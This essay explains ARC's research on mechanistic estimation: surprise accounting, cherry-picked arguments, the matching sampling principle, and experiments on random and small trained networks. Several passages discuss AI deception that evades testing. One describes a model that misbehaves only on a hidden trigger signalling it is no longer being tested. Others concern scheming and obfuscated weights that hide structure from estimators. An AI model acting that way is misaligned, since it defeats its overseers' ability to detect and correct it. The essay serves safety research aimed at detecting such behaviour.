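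The number of bits depends on which alternatives we consider. Noticing the final OR counts as 1 bit only if the designer was choosing between AND and OR. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, it would count as 4 bits. A hidden search should also raise the total. If someone tries 1,000 patterns and reports the one that holds, that choice should add about 10 bits, but a reader who sees only the successful pattern doesn't know to add them.

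### Who has to notice a picked argument?

In 2024, Christiano and colleagues asked what an estimator should return when an argument computes all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones. The estimator could detect the cherry-picking, or it could add up the positive terms while a separate measure of quality marks the argument as poor. They proposed surprise accounting as a possible measure, with a penalty for each computation in the argument.

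Under such a measure, each computed digit in the twenty-digit example carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits of surprise, because it has ten possible values. The behaviour to explain is that the digits sum to 78, which by default has a probability of about 2%.

| Digits shown | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| the nine digits of 5 or more | 17.4 + 29.9 = 47.3 | 12.9 | 60.2 |
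| all twenty | 66.4 | 0 | 66.4 |

The picked digits do badly in both columns, since they take 47.3 bits and make the true sum more surprising than it was before. But the estimator doesn't use this table, so it still returns 109.5. Christiano and colleagues point out that surprise accounting would not prevent the estimator from being fooled. It would help a search for good arguments, because it favours short ones that explain a property of the sum over ones that compute all or part of it.

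We could connect the two by passing on only the arguments that lower the total surprise. This would block the nine picked digits, but it would also block the full calculation, which has the highest total surprise even though it gives exactly the right answer. The estimate would stay at 90. Nothing about these digits makes 78 a special result, so the calculation isn't worth doing as an explanation. A measure of how well an argument explains something is therefore a poor guide to whether it will make an estimate more accurate.

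The last column also relies on knowing that the true sum is 78. When nobody knows the answer, we can only measure how surprising a claim is to the estimator, which may already have seen misleading arguments.

### Scoring explanations of trained networks

By 2026, ARC had applied surprise accounting to small trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. One ten-parameter network, trained to identify which of two numbers is smaller, is wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

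The network compares two scores, and the difference between them is a simple linear formula in each of six regions of possible inputs. ARC explained the low error rate with three sets of checks:

- the signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of four of them is larger or smaller than 1 in size, for 14 bits;
- which of the two coefficients in the formula is larger in each of four regions, for 4 bits;
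- that the two coefficients agree to within one part in 2¹¹ in each of the other two regions, for 22 bits.

The total is about 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total matches the amount of optimization that training put into the network, and it judges that 40 bits plausibly does. The estimate took a handful of operations, while random testing would have needed tens of thousands of samples to be as precise.

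This standard makes it somewhat harder for an explainer to be selective. Someone who left out the 22-bit check couldn't explain why the error rate is so low, and the missing bits would count as remaining surprise. Tests of circuits in language models often don't reveal omissions in this way, because two circuits that share no components can both get perfect scores.

The method soon becomes difficult to apply because the number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth. Checking them one by one would take more bits than the weights contain. ARC more or less understands a 32-parameter network, after using the network's approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. It does not fully understand a 432-parameter network, despite substantial effort.

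For its current goal of outperforming random sampling, ARC uses a more practical measure, the average squared error of an estimate for a given amount of computation. An estimate for a single network might be close by luck, so ARC tests a method over many versions of the network, for example by adding noise to the weights. Using many versions also makes the test harder to pass by picking arguments that suit one network. But the test compares estimates with the true accuracy, which nobody can measure for very rare failures.

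Surprise accounting has a similar weakness. Suppose a network passes a million random tests, and its true failure rate is one in a million. An explanation that implies this rate leaves about 1.4 bits of surprise in the test results, while one that implies a rate of one in a trillion leaves almost none. If two yes-or-no checks would reveal the higher rate, including them would raise the total by about 3.4 bits, so a search for the lowest total would leave them out.

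## Can the explanation be fixed before the question is asked?

An explainer has to know the question to pick arguments that push the answer up. Under ARC's recent plans, a program would finish the explanation before any question is asked, then use it for many questions.

In the older picture, an estimator G(X | π) receives an argument π about one quantity X, and each new quantity needs a new argument. In 2026, Paul Christiano described a newer picture with a family of estimators, G_m(X | π), where m is the amount of computation the estimator may use. For a network with random weights, π can be empty. For a trained network, π describes the structure that training has built in. If the network has a trillion parameters, ARC hopes that a single π of roughly the same size, learned during training, will help answer typical questions about it. π omits unstructured details, which the estimator works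 out as m grows.

The layer of ten units has 23 pairs of units with a covariance of +0.1 and 22 pairs with −0.1. An explainer who knew that the question was the average square of the units' sum could list only the positive pairs, which made the estimate 4.4 too high. If the explainer must instead submit the list before somebody puts a random plus or minus sign in front of each unit in the sum, each missing pair raises or lowers the new answer by 0.2, with equal probability. Whichever 23 pairs the explainer listed, the typical error is 0.2 × √22, or about 0.9, and the explainer can't choose its direction. The explainer can reduce the typical error only by listing more pairs. Listing 40 reduces it to about 0.45, and listing all 45 removes it.

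### Where the room for steering returns

This protection depends on the question being typical. Reversing all ten signs leaves the square unchanged, so there are 512 questions of this kind about the ten units, and naming one takes nine bits. Someone who reads the list of positive pairs and then asks about the plain sum gets an error of 4.4 again.

According to ARC, a question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice in addition to π. Whoever writes that advice knows the question and can choose among 2ⁿ versions. Under the assumptions of the earlier menu calculation, 20 bits of choice can shift an estimate by about 5.3 standard deviations on average, and 100 bits by about 11.8. Even 100 bits is much less choice than writing a trillion-parameter π to suit one question would allow.

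But an explainer can guess some questions in advance. For example, anyone about to release a powerful network will want to know how often it will do something catastrophic. So fixing the explanation before the question is asked isn't enough. The process that produces π must also reward accuracy across many questions, without favoring a reassuring answer to this one.

### The matching sampling principle

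ARC compares its estimators with ordinary testing. If we run a network on N random inputs and average the outputs, the squared error is typically the variance of the output divided by N. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator with suitable advice can always do at least as well with the same computation. The summary of *Low probability estimation*, an October 2025 talk, suggests that the principle might also formally define mechanistic interpretability.

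An early version required only that every network have a short π from which the estimator could compute its average output. That doesn't work, because π could simply contain the answer. The Alignment Research Center therefore gives the network M two inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x. The context plays the part of the question, and π can't depend on it. If θ stands for the network's parameters and ε² for 1/N, the requirement is

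E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over random contexts. The right side is the average squared error of testing with N samples. The estimator may take about as long as those N runs, and the length of π may be at most a constant multiple of the length of θ. Writing down the answer for one context is now almost useless, because a random draw will nearly always produce a different context.

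ARC doesn't require accuracy in every context. A context could encode an entire program, and a π written beforehand can't describe the structure of a program that somebody chooses later.

Because the principle limits only the average squared error, it allows large errors in rare contexts. If a random draw picks a context with probability 2⁻ⁿ, the squared error there can be 2ⁿ times the permitted average, as long as the other contexts have almost none. Suppose the outputs are yes or no, about equally often, and N is 10,000. Sampling then has a typical error of 0.5 percentage points. For a context that takes 10 bits to specify (n = 10), the principle allows an error of 16 points. At 20 bits, the limit is above 100 points, so the principle guarantees nothing about that context.

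A developer can't use π without a way to find it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version. A training program turns a string of random bits into a network. An explaining program receives the same random bits, takes about as long as the training, and produces π. Training and explaining together would take about twice as much computation as training alone, an increase ARC considers small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

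Neither version requires the estimator to check that π is true. Such a check may be impossible, as in ARC's example of a training program that tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining program can observe this search and record that the network is lucky, but no short argument would let the estimator confirm it. Making advice verifiable would multiply the estimator's permitted running time by the length of θ, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible in practice.

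This differs greatly from our original problem, in which the explainer of the twenty digits could leave things out but showed only correct calculations. An unverified π could also contain false statements, and the estimator would accept them. The guarantee would come from the explaining program, which would have to produce accurate advice on average over the randomness of training.

### What "mechanistic" rules out

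ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones, and this applies to every part of a network as well as to the whole. If two units in different layers rise and fall together on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimator would still have to derive any general correlation between them from the weights.

Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center illustrates the rule with prime factors. The Liouville function, λ(i), is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. We want the average of λ(i) over all whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

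A sampler evaluates λ at m random points and divides the total by m. A mechanistic estimator starts with a default value of 0 for λ at every number. It may evaluate the same m points, but it must divide their total by 2³⁰, because the numbers it hasn't evaluated still count as 0.

Suppose that 520 of 1,000 random numbers give +1 and 480 give −1, for a total of 40. The sampler's estimate is 40/1,000 = 0.04, and the mechanistic estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the values behave like random signs, the true average typically has a size of about 1/√(2³⁰), or 0.00003, so the mechanistic estimate is typically off by about that much. The sampler's typical error is 0.03, about a thousand times larger. Nearly all of the mechanistic estimate's advantage comes from the default, since the 1,000 evaluations hardly change the estimate.

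An explainer who picks the numbers can barely change the mechanistic estimate. Showing 1,000 numbers with λ = +1 would make the sampling estimate of the average 1, but would raise the mechanistic estimate by less than one millionth. Raising the mechanistic estimate to 0.01 would take more than ten million picked numbers.

The default could be wrong, though. Winer's estimate assumes that λ averages zero and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. Mathematicians had long ago proved the first assumption. Winer calls the second unproven but writes that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes. The hypothesis was open at the time and was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI.

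The theorem settles somewhat less than Winer's remark suggests. It is equivalent to saying that the running total λ(1) + … + λ(N) grows more slowly than N^(1/2 + δ) for every positive δ. The total therefore stays nearly as small as it would for random signs, and zero is an extremely good estimate of the average when N is large. But a small total doesn't make the separate values independent. The total of +1, −1, +1, −1, … never exceeds 1, yet each term determines the next. Independence would also require, for instance, that λ(i) × λ(i + 1) average zero, which is a case of a separate statement, Chowla's conjecture. And because the theorem concerns growth, it doesn't by itself give a definite limit for N = 2³⁰.

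The same function shows why ARC distrusts extrapolation. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that the running total is never positive after the first number. This holds for every N up to 906,150,256 and fails at the next one.

ARC doesn't claim that its defaults are always right, only that some argument could correct any default that fails badly.

Suppose a circuit with 100 binary inputs outputs 1 on 49% of the possible input combinations, where a simple argument predicts 50%. With so many combinations, chance alone could hardly produce a gap that wide. One explanation might be that the output depends on only ten of the inputs, which leaves 1,024 cases, and that the circuit happens to output 1 in slightly fewer than half of them. Then π would contain only the fact about the ten inputs, and the estimator would spend its time checking cases. If it can check 512 of the 1,024 and counts the rest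 as 50/50, its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a sampler with 512 runs. With only ten checks, the estimator's error would be 1.6 points, compared with 16 for a sampler with ten runs.

### Random networks

Networks with random weights are the simplest test, because π is empty and there is no explainer. Wu and colleagues estimated the average of each output for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each and inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. They used a refined form of cumulant propagation that tracks every cumulant up to a chosen order, apart from some shortcuts that apply equally to all units, so nobody selects which cumulants to include.

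They compared its squared error with that of sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. The method had lower error over a range of operation counts in which the largest was about ten million times the smallest. In some cases it matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations.

They also proved that for networks of a fixed depth, the time required is proportional to n/ε², where n is the width, compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n². The function in their experiments, which replaces negative values with zero, isn't a polynomial, but they expect the proof could be extended to it.

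These results are about accuracy per operation. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously tried to optimize it for the hardware. The researchers also used their estimates to train one network to imitate another. This worked, but no better than ordinary training.

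Depth is a more serious limit. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with L hidden layers, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error, relative to the variance of the output, of at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. We can compare this with sampling if we ignore the constants. For K = 3, the faster version of the method takes roughly as much compute as n = 256 runs of the network here.

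| Hidden layers | (L/256)³ | Samples needed for the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/262,144 | 262,144 |
| 8 | 1/32,768 | 32,768 |
| 32 | 1/512 | 512 |

With four layers, the method is equivalent to taking 262,144 samples but needs only as much computation as a few hundred. With 32 layers it is equivalent to about 512 samples, and the constants we ignored could easily cancel the remaining advantage.

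Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* confirms that the method breaks down as depth grows. The contest's warm-up round used networks with 8 layers of 256 units, and the first full round uses 32 layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*. One contestant tested the published approach at 32 layers and found that it performed worse than sampling.

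ARC has matched sampling on several other random problems. One is to find the chance that a random point lies on the chosen side of each of k random planes through the centre of a sphere. For each plane in turn, the estimator multiplies its current description of the allowed region by that plane's condition, then replaces the result with the closest simple polynomial to keep the description from growing too long. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* calls such methods deduction–projection estimators and applies them to random logic formulas and to permanents of random matrices. In 2024 ARC had failed to find a natural way to combine arguments about permanents. The newer method starts without any arguments, so it doesn't have to combine arguments from different people.

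### Trained networks

Training can make a few high-order cumulants far more important than the low-order ones, and a method that drops the high-order ones will then fail. ARC first tried to solve this problem for networks with one very wide hidden layer of random weights and a trained output layer. Here, π holds the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network just before its final activation function. π has room for all the coefficients the estimator needs, so nobody has to choose among them. ARC believed a program could learn the coefficients alongside the network. The remaining difficulty was adding up an infinite series built from them, which ARC had only partly solved by the end of 2025.

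The small trained networks in ARC's AlgZoo collection show how much work remains. ARC roughly matched sampling on a 32-parameter network that finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. A 432-parameter network with 16 hidden units reads ten numbers one at a time and finds the second-largest with 95.3% accuracy.

ARC worked out what five of these units do. One approximately records the largest number seen up to the step before last. Another records how much the latest number has raised that maximum. The others compare the latest number with the maximum of the earlier ones, in two cases leaving out one earlier number. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because removing the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum. Using this idea, the researchers built a network by hand with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy.

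Yet they couldn't estimate the trained network's accuracy from what they had learned. Most of the other 11 units have many strong connections and fit no such simple description, and small errors in the approximations matter more in the more complex units. They have a list of true statements about five units but can't tell how much the missing statements matter. ARC would regard matching sampling on this network as a major research breakthrough.

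### What sampling cannot check

Sampling is a good check on an estimator when the event is common enough to appear in the sample. A few thousand runs of the 432-parameter network would show that it is wrong about 5% of the time, which would discredit any mechanistic estimate far from that figure. Sampling can still check a probability of two in a million, but it needs tens of millions of runs.

Sampling can't check the numbers that a safety argument may need. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a program flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one in a million inputs, and the structure of the network shows that they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to roughly estimate each condition's probability, but observing a catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸ samples.

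The result holds only if the three conditions are independent. Suppose one input in a billion contains a phrase that makes all three true. Each condition's probability rises from 1 in a million to 1.001 in a million, a change too small to detect with three million samples. But the probability of a catastrophe rises by a factor of a billion, from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁹. An explanation that left out the phrase would still pass every practical test.

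The matching sampling principle wouldn't rule out such an explanation either. Answering "zero" beats N samples when the true probability is below 1/N, so an estimator that always answers "zero" meets the standard for rare enough events without using any information about the network. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator good enough to match sampling on every kind of network will do far better than sampling on highly structured ones. The results on random networks support this for moderately rare events, but there is no comparable evidence yet for trained networks.

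Testers may also be unable to produce the dangerous input. A model might misbehave only when its input contains the factors of a particular very large number, perhaps as a sign that it is no longer being tested. If the testers can't factor the number, they won't find that input however much they sample, but the model's parameters might still contain the check for it.

### What may an explanation take for granted?

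A researcher who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 left with strong doubts that the programme could succeed. The main doubt concerned facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does, and an explanation has to accept this as given. But if the explanation may also accept as given that the model behaves well whenever we ask it to, it will miss the deception that ARC wants to detect.

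ARC planned at the time to use a scoring rule to direct the search towards whatever most needed explaining. The critic didn't see how anyone could write such a rule. A model may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity accounts for both. A rule that rewarded deeper explanations might lead the search to rediscover Newton's theory and use up its budget before reaching anything dangerous.

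Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer needs such a rule. He said that everything inside a purely computational system should have an explanation, and that π should cover all the structure the model has learned, whether or not it looks important. ARC had once considered treating "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact about a chess program. It now thinks an estimator should be able to calculate how much less often the program wins after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing out games.

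Brute facts would then be needed only for real-world data, which ARC allows an estimator to learn about from samples. ARC treats data differently from the model's parameters because training has optimized the parameters to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, while nobody has optimized the world that way, unless someone has tampered with the data.

A simple case shows how the two kinds of learning fit together. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is really 0, and we want the probability that an input exceeds 3. The true probability is 0.135%. If we count how many of 1,000 samples exceed 3, the typical error is 0.116 percentage points, nearly as large as the probability itself. If we use the samples only to estimate the mean and then calculate the probability from the curve, the typical error is about 0.014 points.

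ARC still has to choose which facts about the data to accept, and it relies on simplicity to do so. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts wouldn't accept it. The critic had objected earlier that a preference for simplicity doesn't necessarily get rid of scheming, and that an explanation must reliably cover scheming even when it doesn't affect the model's performance. Christiano's answer depends on explaining all the learned structure, so that nobody has to single out scheming in advance.

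I find the new division clearer than the old one, but ARC hasn't tested it.

ARC plans to return to real-world data once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. Christiano thinks there is a less than 50% chance that good explanations are practical to find, and about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time. If the approach is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

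### Do statistics and logic belong in one theory?

A mathematician who spent about three months at ARC had a different objection. Heuristic arguments are supposed to combine statistical assumptions, such as independence, with logical proof. To the mathematician, statistical assumptions and proof seemed like two separate subjects that happened to meet in a few examples, such as the twin primes. Similarly, DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, but that doesn't mean there is a single theory of chemistry and information.

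The mathematician later withdrew most of this criticism after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about why some circuits have properties that would be extremely unlikely in a random function. A circuit might output 1 unusually often for a statistical reason, such as having more OR gates than AND gates in its last layers. Another might always output 0 for a logical reason, because it searches for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis and there are none. A complete explanation has to include both kinds of reason, often for the same circuit.

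The mathematician still expects limits. Some true statements have no proof in any given system of axioms, and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour from anyone without the key. So a theory of this kind might work for many realistic networks but fail for ones designed to defeat it.

### Structure hidden in the weights

Cryptography threatens any method that reads a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, which Winer describes as rewriting a program so that no observer with a realistic amount of computing time can learn anything from the code beyond what the program outputs for each input. If somebody did this to a network's weights, an estimator that examined them would do no better than one that could only run the network.

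ARC proposes building π while the model trains. Each time the model learns a new fact or rule of thumb, the explaining program would add it to π, before later training steps could obscure it. If a model learned that a certain chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer, π would contain that fact, and the estimate of catastrophic risk could take it into account even if no human knew it.

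This would help only a developer who can observe the whole training run. Someone who downloads the finished weights has no record of the run and would have to trust a π that came with them. The estimator can't verify that π, and whoever supplied it could easily have guessed that the first question would be about safety.
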